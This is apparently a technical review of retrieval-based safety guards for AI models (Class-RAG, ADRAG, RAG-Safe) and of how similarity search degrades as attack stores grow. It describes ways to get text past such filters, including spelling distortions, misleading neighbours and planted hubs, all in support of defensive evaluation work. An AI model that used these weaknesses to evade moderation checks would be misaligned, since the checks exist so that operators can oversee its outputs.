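More than half of the improvement on unaltered I2P++ prompts came from the first 212 new entries. Three successive doublings then added 0.086, 0.051 and 0.106 to the score. Performance had not levelled off at 1,691 entries, but the gain per hundred entries fell from 0.150 for the first 212 to 0.013 for the last 841.

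The averages rise at every step, but some individual scores fall. With extra spaces in the I2P++ prompts, the score fell from 0.497 to 0.470 when the number of new entries rose from 212 to 425. With split words, it fell from 0.525 to 0.486 between 425 and 850 entries. Chen and colleagues built one library of each size and give no error margins, so some of the variation may come from which examples the clustering happened to keep.

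The experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that covering a new type of prompt more thoroughly improves results on that type. Entries of that type increased eightfold, from 212 to 1,691, but the whole library grew by only 20%, from 7,262 entries to 8,741. All the new entries came from the same two datasets as the test prompts. In real use, a library would mostly grow by adding entries on other topics, which may be irrelevant to a given request or have labels that conflict with older entries. Chen and colleagues did not test whether Class-RAG stays accurate when thousands of unrelated entries are added.

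Adding entries might do less damage in Class-RAG than in Alanova and colleagues' threshold filter, where a new entry could only raise a prompt's score. In Class-RAG, a new entry can affect a prompt only by replacing one of the four retrieved examples, which must have the same label and be less similar to the prompt. New safe entries can also correct wrongful refusals.

*Case as Judge* also reports that larger libraries improve moderation because they cover more rare risks and fine distinctions in policy. It limits this claim to libraries expanded with quality control, which is sensible given the labels in Class-RAG's own library.

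The experiment provides no evidence about speed. Chen and colleagues call the system "real-time" in the paper's revised title but report no timings, and an exact search of 8,741 entries is trivial for a modern processor. Guo and colleagues later measured speed for ADRAG, another guard that retrieves examples.

### More examples, or a different embedding model

An operator can also retrieve more entries for each prompt. With the full library, average AUPRC on I2P++ rose from 0.303 with no examples to 0.632 with two, 0.677 with four, 0.715 with six and 0.721 with eight. On Unsafe Diffusion it rose from 0.932 to 0.980 over the same range. Most of the benefit came from the first two examples, one safe and one unsafe. On unaltered I2P++ prompts, AUPRC was 0.795 with two examples, 0.791 with four and 0.838 with six.

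Extra examples lengthen the guard's input on every request, whereas extra library entries mainly take up storage, so Chen and colleagues favour enlarging the library. But using six examples instead of four improved the score on unaltered prompts by 0.047, nearly as much as growing the new set from 425 to 850 entries. The longer input may therefore be worthwhile if good examples are hard to collect. *Case as Judge* found diminishing gains only beyond 16 retrieved cases, but its system counts votes, and an extra vote probably takes less compute than an extra example in a prompt.

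Chen and colleagues compared the DRAGON embedding model with WPIE, which Meta had trained on moderation data. DRAGON did better, with an average AUPRC of 0.938 against 0.912 on the standard CoPro test and 0.920 against 0.901 on the harder one. Both scored 1.000 on unaltered prompts, so the differences come entirely from distorted text. On the harder test, Class-RAG with WPIE embeddings did slightly worse than the classifier without retrieval, which scored 0.915. They ran this comparison only on CoPro, not on I2P++, where the guard depends much more on finding the right examples.

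### Whether the guard follows the examples

A new library entry changes a verdict only if the classifier follows it. Chen and colleagues tested this by reversing every label in the CoPro library and removing the explanations. The verdict changed to "unsafe" for 99.5% of the safe test prompts, but to "safe" for only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training.

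This suggests that operators could use the library to block new kinds of content much more easily than to allow content the guard wrongly blocks. If the guard already classifies a request as harmful, adding safe examples might rarely correct the mistake. However, reversing the labels in a whole library is an extreme test, and a safe example with a good explanation might change the guard's decision more often.

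### Distorted prompts

People sometimes disguise a prompt by changing its spelling. Chen and colleagues used Augly, a program that modifies text, to make eight versions of each test set. The table shows the results on the harder CoPro test and, in the last column, on I2P++ with the full library.

| Change to the text | CoPro: WPIE | CoPro: Llama-3-8B, no retrieval | CoPro: Class-RAG | I2P++: Class-RAG |
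|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.941 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.791 |
| Capital letters | 0.853 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.843 |
| Punctuation inside words | 0.570 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.318 |
| Extra text | 0.939 | 0.886 | 0.889 | 0.816 |
| Extra spaces | 0.698 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.601 |
| Merged words | 0.907 | 0.917 | 0.895 | 0.815 |
| Similar-looking characters | 0.708 | 0.709 | 0.780 | 0.549 |
| Typing errors | 0.785 | 0.825 | 0.839 | 0.742 |
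| Split words | 0.839 | 0.894 | 0.874 | 0.613 |
| Average | 0.804 | 0.915 | 0.920 | 0.677 |

(AUPRC. The December revision prints 0.912 as the I2P++ average in one table, but the rows average 0.677, the figure in its text.)

Chen and colleagues conclude that retrieval makes the classifier more robust. On the standard CoPro test, Class-RAG averaged 0.938 and the Llama classifier averaged 0.908. On the harder test, Class-RAG led by only 0.005, and retrieval made results worse for merged or split words. Retrieval helped most when similar-looking characters replaced letters. In both tests, WPIE, a model with only four layers, beat Class-RAG on prompts with extra text and on those with merged words.

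Punctuation inside words had no effect on Class-RAG's score on CoPro, but it reduced the score on I2P++ from 0.791 to 0.318. The Llama results show that the guard could classify such prompts on CoPro without any examples. It needed good examples on I2P++, and the punctuation probably stopped the search from finding them. In one published example of this kind of failure, spaces split the words of a prompt describing a clock tower behind a building. The search returned two sentences about old men, one about a dancer at a festival and one about a giggling child.

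These are mild tests of security, because the program made the same kinds of change to safe and unsafe prompts and nobody adjusted the wording until it got past the guard. Capital letters even raised the I2P++ score. An operator could reverse some of these changes before the search, for example by removing punctuation from the middle of words.

### Later studies of retrieval in moderation

Salinas-Medina and Liu (2026), in *RAG-Safe*, tested two conventional retrieval pipelines. The commercial one used a paid embedding service and a hosted language model, and the open one used Faiss and a local Llama 3 model. Both had a recall of 0.44, so they missed 56% of the unsafe items.

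RAG-Safe adds paraphrases of examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe, retrieves a more varied set of examples, and sets the decision rule to favour catching unsafe content. Recall rose to about 0.56 in both pipelines, while overall accuracy stayed at about 0.66. If accuracy stayed the same as recall rose, the system must also have wrongly flagged more safe items. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, a 12-point rise in recall would imply a similar rise in FRR.

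A classifier without retrieval behaved similarly, and Salinas-Medina and Liu conclude that the gains don't depend on the architecture. The extra data and the lower threshold may therefore have produced much of the improvement.

The researchers split the original samples into training and test sets before paraphrasing them, and kept every paraphrase in the same set as its source. A search therefore couldn't succeed by finding a reworded copy of the test item, whereas such copies may have helped Class-RAG on I2P++. However, the abstract describes the test set only as "compact", with no sample count, and the researchers did not test Class-RAG itself. The study is a warning that adding retrieval to a language model doesn't guarantee good moderation, but it can't establish how much unsafe content such systems usually miss.

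Retrieval did much better in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026), which tested moderation on 934 risky and 566 harmless items. Retrieval raised recall from 95.7% to 98.8% and the FRR from 6.4% to 7.1%, which means about 29 fewer misses and about four more wrongful flags. Recall had little room to improve, but retrieval also raised the share of items put in the right category from 46.7% to 82.1%. Randomly chosen entries raised that share only to 57.0%, so most of the gain came from finding relevant ones.

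## What happens to similarity search as the store grows

Class-RAG's library held at most 8,741 entries, and SCR's store held about 50,000. A store that collects attacks for years could become much larger. Search might then become too slow, which is the easier problem to solve, or it might stay fast but return the wrong entries.

Nearly all the evidence comes from searches of ordinary documents, images or video. This applies to the measurements of index speed and recall, the experiments on very large indexes, the work on the limits of embeddings, and the studies of "hubs" (entries that appear in the results for many unrelated requests). Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments on a safety store.

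### Exact search

An exact search of a store of N embeddings, each made of d numbers, takes N × d multiplications. With 1,024 numbers per embedding, that is about 51 million for 50,000 entries and about a billion for one million.

Modern processors can run exact search quickly. *As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) reports search times on an Apple M1 laptop, using a small model whose embeddings have 384 numbers. The median search took 9 milliseconds with 1,000 passages and 41 with one million. The time grew much less than the store, probably because embedding the query takes about the same few milliseconds however large the store is. Exact search is therefore enough for a store of 50,000 entries with light traffic.

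Memory also grows in proportion to the number of entries. If each number takes four bytes, a million embeddings need

1,000,000 × 1,024 × 4 bytes = 4.1 GB

At 50,000 entries the figure is 0.2 GB, far less than the 29 GB that SCR's embedding model occupies. Actual memory use is higher. The same calculation gives 1.5 GB for Zerhoudi and colleagues' million embeddings, but their program's memory use peaked at 4.9 GB, presumably because it also held the passages and the embedding model.

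Embedding the entries takes much longer than searching them. The laptop needed 47.5 minutes to embed a million passages and less than a second to build an exact index from the embeddings. An operator can save the embeddings and then embed only new entries. But embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so switching embedding models means embedding the whole store again.

### Approximate search

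Approximate indexes save time by comparing the request with only part of the store. The usual measure of their accuracy is recall, the share of the true k nearest entries that the search returns.

An inverted-file index (IVF) divides the store into partitions, usually by K-means clustering. The search compares the request with the centre of each partition, then with every entry in the nearest few. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 100 partitions and searched 10, so each search covered roughly a tenth of the store. IVF can miss a close entry if it lies in a partition that wasn't searched. Searching more partitions raises recall but takes longer.

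HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) links each entry to a limited number of others nearby, such as 32. Some entries also appear in sparser upper layers, where the links cover longer distances. A search has three steps:

1. It starts in the top layer and follows links towards the request, dropping to the next layer when no link leads closer.
2. In the bottom layer, which contains every entry, it keeps a list of the closest candidates found so far. It repeatedly takes the closest one it hasn't examined and checks that entry's links.
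3. When it has examined every candidate on the list, it returns the k closest.

A longer candidate list makes the search slower but less likely to miss a close entry.

| Passages | Index | Relevant passages found in the top ten | Median time | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Exact | 89.2% | 27 ms | 0.4 s |
| 500,000 | HNSW | 87.7% | 15 ms | about 1 min |
| 500,000 | IVF | 85.8% | 15 ms | 0.7 s |
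| 1,000,000 | Exact | 86.8% | 41 ms | 0.8 s |
| 1,000,000 | HNSW | 83.3% | 11 ms | 3.2 min |
| 1,000,000 | IVF | 79.0% | 15 ms | 1.5 s |

(Zerhoudi and colleagues' results on the M1 laptop. Build times exclude embedding.)

At one million passages, HNSW was almost four times as fast as exact search, but its recall of relevant passages was 3.5 percentage points lower. IVF's recall was 7.8 points lower, but its index was much quicker to build. Both losses more than doubled when the collection doubled, because the settings stayed the same. HNSW's median search time also fell from 15 to 11 milliseconds. A larger collection is unlikely to make search faster, so differences of a few milliseconds here probably don't mean much.

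HNSW's links take up memory too. With 32 links of four bytes per entry, a million entries need another 0.13 GB, which is small next to 4.1 GB of embeddings. A denser graph mostly adds build time. In one test in *ANN Search* (2026), the configuration that met a 90% recall target had twice as many links as one that met only a looser measure of accuracy. It took about 18 times as long to build but used 1.6% more memory. But *MUSE* (2025) reports that HNSW ran out of memory on mobile hardware at the highest recall settings, and that IVF's simpler storage suits such devices better.

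### How the cost of approximate search grows

The developers of HNSW claimed that the cost of a search grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, and many database companies repeat this. If so, each doubling of the store would add the same small number of comparisons. Maghrebi, Eslami and Dayan (2026), in *A Power Law in Logarithm's Clothing*, point out that the original experiments used only artificial embeddings with at most eight numbers. They tested eight datasets, raised the search effort whenever recall fell below a target, and found that the cost usually followed

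comparisons ∝ N^c, with c between 0 and 1

The fitted formula gives an exponent c of about 0.27 for two collections of text embeddings, at 95% recall and fairly ordinary settings. Each doubling of the store raises the number of comparisons by about 21%, and growth from 50,000 entries to one million multiplies it by about 2.2. At 99% recall, c is about 0.40, and the same growth multiplies the number of comparisons by about 3.3. These are estimates, but they suggest that searching a much larger safety store would be practical.

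Searching a larger store takes more computation because more entries are almost equally close to the query. In these tests, at least 80% of the comparisons were with entries close to the query, where the search has to separate the nearest entries from the near-ties.

If the operator doesn't change the settings as the store grows, search time barely changes but recall falls. Yoshimi, Terasaki and Yamada (2026), in *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent*, saw this in an index of software documentation. When the index grew from about 20,000 passages to about 73,000, the share of test questions with a correct result in the top five fell from 100% to 95%. Lengthening HNSW's candidate list from 100 to 500 raised the share to 99%.

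This failure would be easy to overlook in a safeguard, because the search still returns five entries and raises no error even when it misses the stored attack that should have matched. Operators can catch the problem by running an exact search on a sample of requests and comparing the results, which Maghrebi and colleagues describe as common practice. At 73,000 entries, operators could also use exact search for every request, unless traffic is heavy.

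Some reported slowdowns have little to do with the index. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that the time within which 95% of retrievals finished rose by about 87% when a collection grew from 5,000 to 50,000 documents, and attributes this modest growth to approximate search. But retrieval from 50,000 documents took about seven seconds by this measure, while an exact search of a million passages took a small fraction of a second on Zerhoudi and colleagues' laptop. Most of the seven seconds must come from other steps, such as reranking, in which a model reads the retrieved documents and reorders them.

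### The chance of a false match

Even a perfect search for the nearest entries can produce a wrong decision, and this becomes more likely as the store grows. Take a safeguard that refuses a request if any stored attack reaches the similarity threshold τ. Let p be the chance that one particular entry reaches τ for a harmless request. The request avoids that entry with probability 1 − p. If entries match independently of each other, it avoids all N with probability (1 − p)^N, so

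chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at one in a million:

| Entries in the store | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% |
| 200,000 | 18.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% |

To keep the chance at 1% with a million entries, the operator would need a p of about one in 100 million. The operator would have to raise τ to achieve this, and the filter would then miss more reworded attacks.

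The independence assumption is wrong for real stores, mainly because they contain near-duplicates. Suppose 50,000 entries consist of 1,000 jailbreak templates, each stored with 50 slightly different questions. A harmless request that matches one version of a template will probably match the other 49 too, so the store behaves more like 1,000 entries than 50,000. The chance of a false match is then about 0.1% instead of 4.9%.

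Harmless requests also differ from each other. Suppose that one in a hundred resembles an attack and has a p of one in 10,000, while the rest never match anything. The average p is still one in a million. At 50,000 entries, the safeguard refuses 99.3% of the requests that resemble attacks, or 1.0% of all harmless requests. Growing the store to a million entries hardly changes the overall rate. An operator who looks only at this rate might be satisfied, even though a chemistry student whose requests resemble attacks is refused almost every time.

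Alanova and colleagues' filter allows a rough check of the formula. The filter flagged 63.2% of harmless prompts with a quarter of its codebook and 80.1% with the full codebook. The formula predicts 98.2% for the full codebook based on the first figure, so it can greatly exaggerate the effect of a larger store.

### When a guard model reads the closest entries

When a safeguard always gives a guard model the five closest entries, a false match can mislead the model or displace a relevant entry, but it doesn't trigger a refusal by itself.

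Suppose the store holds one entry the guard needs, and let p now be the chance that any given irrelevant entry is closer to the request than that entry is. If p is one in a million and the store has a million irrelevant entries, the same formula gives a 63% chance that at least one of them outranks the right entry. But the right entry drops out of the top five only if at least five irrelevant entries outrank it, and the chance of that is 0.4%.

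Near-duplicates make this worse, although they reduced false matches in the threshold filter. If the million entries are 200,000 texts with five copies each, there is about an 18% chance that an irrelevant text outranks the right entry and its copies fill all five places. This is a strong reason to remove near-duplicates, as Class-RAG's clustering does.

The guard may ignore irrelevant examples and classify the request correctly. It may also rely on them and refuse a harmless request, or allow an attack because it lacks the examples that would have exposed the attack. Class-RAG's results on unfamiliar image prompts show that such errors are a real risk.

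### Experiments with very large indexes

In *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, Reimers and Gurevych (2020) measured how the ranking of the right document changes as an index grows. They used 6,980 real Bing queries, most of which had one passage labelled as relevant. The index started with only the relevant passages, and they added random web passages until it held 8.8 million. They used exact search throughout, so any decline comes from the embeddings.

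The score in the table is 100 times the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the relevant passage in the results. A query counts as zero if that passage isn't in the top ten. BM25 is a standard keyword method that scores passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Some of the embedding models were trained on "hard negatives", which are passages that look relevant but aren't.

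| Search method | 10,000 passages | 100,000 | 1 million | 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 79.93 | 63.88 | 40.14 | 17.56 |
| Embeddings of 768 numbers, no hard negatives | 88.99 | 71.06 | 42.24 | 17.34 |
| Embeddings of 128 numbers, hard negatives | 90.32 | 77.92 | 54.45 | 27.34 |
| Embeddings of 768 numbers, hard negatives | 91.48 | 79.42 | 56.05 | 28.55 |

Every method got much worse as the index grew. The embedding model trained without hard negatives scored nine points higher than BM25 at 10,000 passages but slightly lower at 8.8 million. The method that scores best in a test on a small index may therefore not be the best choice for a large one.

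Training with hard negatives helped far more than using longer embeddings. At the largest size, it added 11 points, while using 768 numbers per embedding instead of 128 added about one and took six times the memory. The equivalent for a safety store might be to train the embedding model on harmless requests that resemble attacks.

Part of the decline could come from added passages that answer the query but aren't labeled as relevant. Reimers and Gurevych therefore ran another test that added only strings of random letters and spaces. With the best model, a random string outranked the relevant passage for 2.12% of queries when the index held 100,000 strings, and for 7.03% when it held 100 million. With BM25 this never happened, since random strings rarely contain the words of a query.

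If the strings matched queries independently of one another, increasing their number from 100,000 to 100 million would have raised the error rate from 2.12% to almost 100%. The rate only tripled, which suggests that the errors are concentrated in a minority of vulnerable queries, much like the chemistry student's requests.

Random letters can be the closest match to a query because real models put their embeddings into a narrow cone, as Reimers and Gurevych explain. Unrelated texts therefore lie much closer together than the number of dimensions suggests. If embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, they would hardly ever be this close by accident. For example, the region within 60 degrees of a query (a cosine of at least 0.5) covers a third of a circle, a quarter of a sphere, and practically none of the space in 768 dimensions.

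Nonsense is more likely to match a query when realistic text surrounds it. Reimers and Gurevych also tested DPR, a model that embeds a title together with a paragraph. With 100 million entries, random paragraphs under random titles outranked the right passage for 0.51% of questions, compared with 12.08% when the titles were real Wikipedia titles. Stored jailbreaks wrapped in ordinary formats, such as ReNeLLM's LaTeX tables, could match harmless requests in the same way.

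Zerhoudi and colleagues found a similar decline with a different embedding model. With exact search, a standard score for ranking quality fell from 0.990 at 1,000 passages to 0.910 at 100,000 and 0.736 at one million. At one million, the top ten results still contained 86.8% of the relevant passages. Retrieving more entries can therefore make up for some of the decline, but the guard then has to process more text.

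Safety stores might do better than this because any of several entries about the same attack can help a safeguard, as in SCR's retrieval test, whereas a document search often has one right answer. They might also do worse. Reimers and Gurevych added random web passages, which mostly had nothing to do with the query, but the entries in a safety store concern similar subjects and often use similar wording, so more of them will be close matches for the same request. The search is probably most likely to miss an attack that has only one stored example.

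### Limits of a single embedding

Some combinations of entries may be impossible to retrieve however well the embedding model is trained. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions an embedding needs if a search must be able to return any possible set of k entries from a store of n. They used embeddings of length one and required every entry in the set to score at least 2γ above every entry outside it.

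The proof compares volumes. Requests that call for different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them can't overlap. All of these balls must also fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. There is one ball for each set, and the number of sets is C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k entries from n. In d dimensions, this gives

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

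For a million entries and a score gap of 0.2 (γ = 0.1), an embedding needs at least 12 numbers to return every possible pair, 27 to return every possible set of five (a common size in safeguards), and 52 to return every possible set of ten. Even small embedding models produce 384 numbers, so this limit doesn't constrain a safeguard that retrieves a handful of entries.

The formula gives only a minimum. Weller and colleagues also had software adjust the embeddings directly, using the right answers, and added entries until it could no longer return every pair. They could do this only with small embeddings, but by extrapolating from the results they estimate that 1,024 numbers would be enough for about four million entries. A real model should do worse because it has to work from the text alone.

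Real models did badly on LIMIT, a test that Weller and colleagues built from this idea. It has 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the right answers in their top 100 results. In a version with just 46 descriptions, the best model's top two results contained less than 60% of the right answers.

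The theorem can't explain most of this failure, because embeddings of 12 numbers are enough for the 46-description version when software can choose the numbers freely. The way the models represent text must be largely responsible. BM25 came close to a perfect score, but its score on the small version fell by more than 89% when Weller and colleagues replaced the items with synonyms. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly when given all 46 descriptions along with the questions.

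LIMIT is unusually hard because its questions cover nearly every possible pair among the 46 relevant descriptions. Requests to a safeguard probably don't need such arbitrary combinations. However, an attack that combines a known disguise with a known harmful topic for the first time could be difficult. The guard might need one example of the disguise and another of the topic, while the search returns five examples of whichever takes up more of the text. Xiang and colleagues' design may partly avoid this, since it searches with a summary of the attack's strategy instead of the full request. Gemini's result suggests that a capable guard could pick out the relevant examples from a mixed set, provided the search retrieves them.

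### Hubs

Some entries appear in the results far more often than others. If a safeguard retrieves five entries for each of 10,000 requests, it returns 50,000 results in total. With 50,000 entries in the store, each entry appears once on average, but a few might appear hundreds of times and many might never appear. Researchers call this pattern hubness and the frequent entries hubs. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes a software package for measuring and reducing hubness, calls entries that no search returns "antihubs".

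Hubs are common in real systems. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) counted how often several text-to-video search systems retrieved each video in a standard benchmark. In every system, a few videos came up extremely often and others never did. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) cites similar findings for word and text embeddings.

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that hubness tends to increase with the number of dimensions. So although longer embeddings may reduce accidental matches, as Reimers and Gurevych found, they may also give a few entries too much influence. However, *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) found that hubs speed up searches in graph indexes, where their many links work as shortcuts.

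In a threshold filter, a hub that describes an attack could cause refusals across many unrelated topics. In a guard that reads five examples, it would repeatedly take one of the five places. If the entry for a new attack is an antihub, no search ever returns it, but the operator who added it may assume that the store now covers the attack. Searches may be especially likely to miss entries for rare attacks. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026), a theoretical study of retrieval, argues that popular topics push niche ones out of the results.

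An operator can look for hubs by logging how often each entry appears in the results for harmless requests. Tests of a new entry should include reworded versions of the attack to check that the search finds the entry. These checks would also help against hubs that an attacker plants.

*Prediction hubs* lists 11 methods for reducing hubness. Several share an idea that, in a simple version, means subtracting an entry's average similarity to a sample of ordinary requests from its similarity to the new request. Suppose entry A scores 0.80 for a new request and 0.70 on average, while entry B scores 0.75 and 0.40. A ranks first before the correction, but the corrected scores are 0.10 for A and 0.35 for B, so B then ranks first. The correction could also hide a useful entry, because an entry for an attack written in ordinary language will be similar to many harmless requests. An operator would need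 to measure the ASR as well as the FRR before using it.

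## ADRAG: keeping the check fast at hundreds of requests per second

An approximate index can search a million entries in about ten milliseconds on a laptop, so the search need not make a safeguard slow. A live service also has to embed each request and run a guard, possibly hundreds of times per second. Guo and colleagues at Apple designed ADRAG (Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guard) for such a service and published it in September 2025. They report a latency under 6 milliseconds at 300 requests per second.

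ADRAG classifies each request as safe or unsafe using similar stored requests and their labels. In one of the paper's examples, a music app user asks for "songs like 'I Deserve to Bleed'". A guard may classify this as unsafe if it has no information that the phrase is a song title. A stored request for the same song, labelled safe, would supply that information without retraining the guard.

### Training on misleading neighbours

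A stored example can also cause a mistake. A guard that has learned to copy the label of a close match will refuse the remark "I don't like the black color" because it resembles a stored racist sentence.

Such mismatches are common in some kinds of data. Guo and colleagues paired requests with stored examples that had a similarity of at least 0.85. Only 1% of the pairs had opposite labels in ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, but 71% did in Dynahate, a hate-speech dataset. Copying the stored example's label would therefore be wrong for most of the Dynahate pairs. A stricter threshold would remove some of these pairs but also some useful unsafe examples.

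They instead train the guard to cope with bad examples. The teacher is a version of ModernBERT, a language model that classifies text in a single pass, with 395 million parameters. It sees the training requests with good examples and with corrupted ones, while the correct label stays the same. The corruption takes several forms:

- A 22-billion-parameter model rewrites stored examples so that they mislead the guard. Reinforcement learning rewards it for each mistake the guard makes, and more for confident mistakes.
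- A different embedding model or similarity measure chooses the examples.
- A lower threshold admits examples that are only loosely related to the request.
- Software adds typing errors and reorders words in both the request and the examples.

Training minimises

total loss = loss with good examples + λ × loss with corrupted examples

where each loss is −ln(probability the guard gives to the correct label), and λ sets the weight of the corrupted examples. Suppose the guard gives the colour remark a 0.9 probability of being safe next to a good example, but only 0.2 next to the racist sentence. The losses are 0.11 and 1.61. With λ at 1, the second makes up over 90% of the total, so training mostly teaches the guard to trust the user's own words when the neighbour conflicts with them.

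### The smaller student and the updated store

The guard that runs in the live service is a student with 149 million parameters. In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's probabilities, which carry more information than the labels alone. A teacher that gives a request a 0.7 probability of being unsafe also shows that the case is borderline. The student's loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

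Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a label, q is the student's, and the sum covers both labels. If the student gives this request 0.9 instead of 0.7, the loss is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.15. It falls to zero when the two models agree. The teacher first trains alone, then both models train together, and finally the student trains while the teacher stays fixed.

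Distillation worked better than direct training. When Guo and colleagues trained the 149-million-parameter model directly on corrupted examples, its best average score in 600 trial runs was 0.792. The distilled student reached 0.821 in 100 runs, close to the teacher's 0.831.

New store entries come from user reports, from staff who review flagged requests, and from a language model that writes examples of rare threats described in the policy. A reported request enters the store only if it has a minimum number of labels and they all agree. This is a sensible precaution, but no published experiment measures the effect of adding entries to a running system.

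### How accurate ADRAG is

The paper's main claim is that ADRAG "achieves 98.5% of WildGuard-7B's performance". WildGuard is an open guard model from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 billion parameters, about 47 times as many as the student. The table gives average scores on eight datasets that Guo and colleagues treat as unfamiliar, and the time within which 99% of classifications finished.

| Guard | Parameters | Eight unfamiliar datasets | WildJailbreak (one of the eight) | Dynahate (familiar to ADRAG) | 99th-percentile latency |
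|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT without retrieval | 395 million | 0.842 | 0.905 | 0.861 | 4.43 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.752 | 50.70 ms |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.862 | 0.964 | 0.630 | 50.55 ms |
| ADRAG teacher | 395 million | 0.861 | 0.932 | 0.889 | 4.43 ms |
| ADRAG student | 149 million | 0.849 | 0.916 | 0.885 | 3.07 ms |

(The averages follow from the published scores. Latency excludes the search.)

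These F1 scores are calculated differently from those for MEMBRANE. Each label's F1 is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, and the published score is the average of the two labels' F1 scores, weighted by how often each label occurs. Readers can't calculate the ASR or the FRR from this score.

The 98.5% is the student's average score, 0.849, divided by WildGuard's, 0.862. By the same measure, the classifier without retrieval reaches 97.7% of WildGuard's average, so most of ADRAG's accuracy comes from a good small classifier. At equal size, ADRAG's retrieval and training raise the average from 0.842 to 0.861. On WildJailbreak, the dataset closest to the attacks a chatbot faces, the student scores 0.916 and WildGuard 0.964.

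Guo and colleagues also claim a 3.3% lead over GPT-4, which is much older than today's best models. That figure matches a comparison with GPT-4's scores when it used prompts it wrote itself. With the human-written prompts used in the main comparison, the lead is 5.4%. GPT-4's score on one dataset, JailJudge, ranged from 0.211 to 0.595 depending on the method, so neither lead is strong evidence of an advantage over GPT-4.

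The eight "unfamiliar" datasets may also not have been entirely unfamiliar to ADRAG. The appendix describes a store built from the training part of each dataset. If this includes those eight, ADRAG could look up examples from the same source as the test requests, which the other guards couldn't do. The store contained no test requests.

### What the ablations can and can't separate

In a smaller experiment, Guo and colleagues trained guards only on WildJailbreak and tested them on six datasets.

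| Guard | Average | ToxicChat | Dynahate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.557 | 0.638 | 0.528 |
| Retrieval, ordinary training | 0.563 | 0.622 | 0.471 |
| Retrieval, training with corrupted examples | 0.600 | 0.689 | 0.516 |
| Distilled student | 0.592 | 0.703 | 0.518 |

Ordinary retrieval barely changed average performance, but it made the guard clearly worse on Dynahate, where most retrieved neighbours have the wrong label. Training with corrupted examples recovered most of that loss, though the guard still did slightly worse on Dynahate than one with no retrieval.

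However, the comparison changes the similarity threshold as well as the training. The guard with ordinary training used only examples with a similarity above 0.85, while the later guards used a threshold of 0.6. At 0.85, only 0.54% of WildJailbreak requests and 14% of ToxicChat requests got any examples, so this guard usually worked without them. At 0.6, the shares were 99% and 79%. Guo and colleagues argue that their training makes the lower threshold usable. That is plausible, but a run at 0.6 with ordinary training would have tested it directly.

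The ADRAG paper also doesn't report the finished guard's score with its store switched off, which an operator would want to know before paying for one. Training on noisy and misleading text can make a classifier more robust in general, so some of the gain from 0.557 to 0.600 might remain without search.

### What the 6 milliseconds include

Guo and colleagues timed the system on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. With the student as guard, 99% of classifications took at most 3.07 ms and 99% of store lookups took at most 1.85 ms, which add up to 4.92 ms. It is unclear whether this total includes embedding the request, because the timings have no separate entry for that step. *Evaluating Modern RAG* (2026) counts embedding as part of retrieval latency and also reports it separately.

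The timing test used an embedding model called Stereo, while the analysis of mismatched labels used one with 1.5 billion parameters, ten times as many as the student guard. That model would probably take longer to run than the classification, so the missing step could matter. If the accuracy tests also used it, the published accuracy and latency are for different systems.

The size of the store used for the 1.85 ms measurement is also unclear. Guo and colleagues mention benchmark collections of roughly 1 to 10 million and 10 to 100 million entries, but don't link the measurement to either. They don't report recall for the timed index.

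The advertised speed advantage of "up to 5.6×" doesn't follow from the table either. Dividing WildGuard's 50.55 ms by the student's 3.07 ms gives a factor of 16, or about 10 with the lookup included. A factor of 5.6 would put ADRAG at 9 ms. Some of the gap also comes from WildGuard writing out answers to three questions one token at a time. Two of the questions concern a model's reply, which these tests left blank, so an operator could stop after the first answer.

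Guo and colleagues report the same latency for the teacher and the classifier without retrieval, even though the teacher has to process extra examples. They evidently used one measurement for both, so their timings don't measure how much the examples slow the guard down.

### How many requests are in progress

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, connects latency with load:

average number in progress = requests per second × average seconds per request

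At 6 ms each, 300 requests per second keep about two in progress at any moment (300 × 0.006 = 1.8). Choi and colleagues measured 2.33 seconds per request for MEMBRANE's faster version, running one request at a time. At that speed, the same traffic would keep 699 requests in progress (300 × 2.33). Handling them would require either many processors or many requests at once on each processor, which would raise the time per request above 2.33 seconds.

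The law holds for any system that keeps up with its traffic, but it doesn't predict how long requests will wait. A simple queue does. Suppose one server checks requests one at a time and takes 5 ms on average, so it can handle at most 200 per second. If requests arrive at random and some checks take longer than others (strictly, if the checking times follow an exponential distribution),

average time = 5 ms / (1 − share of time the server is busy)

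| Requests per second | Server busy | Average time | In progress | Take over 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 10 ms | 1 | 0.005% |
| 150 | 75% | 20 ms | 3 | 0.7% |
| 180 | 90% | 50 ms | 9 | 13.5% |
| 190 | 95% | 100 ms | 19 | 36.8% |

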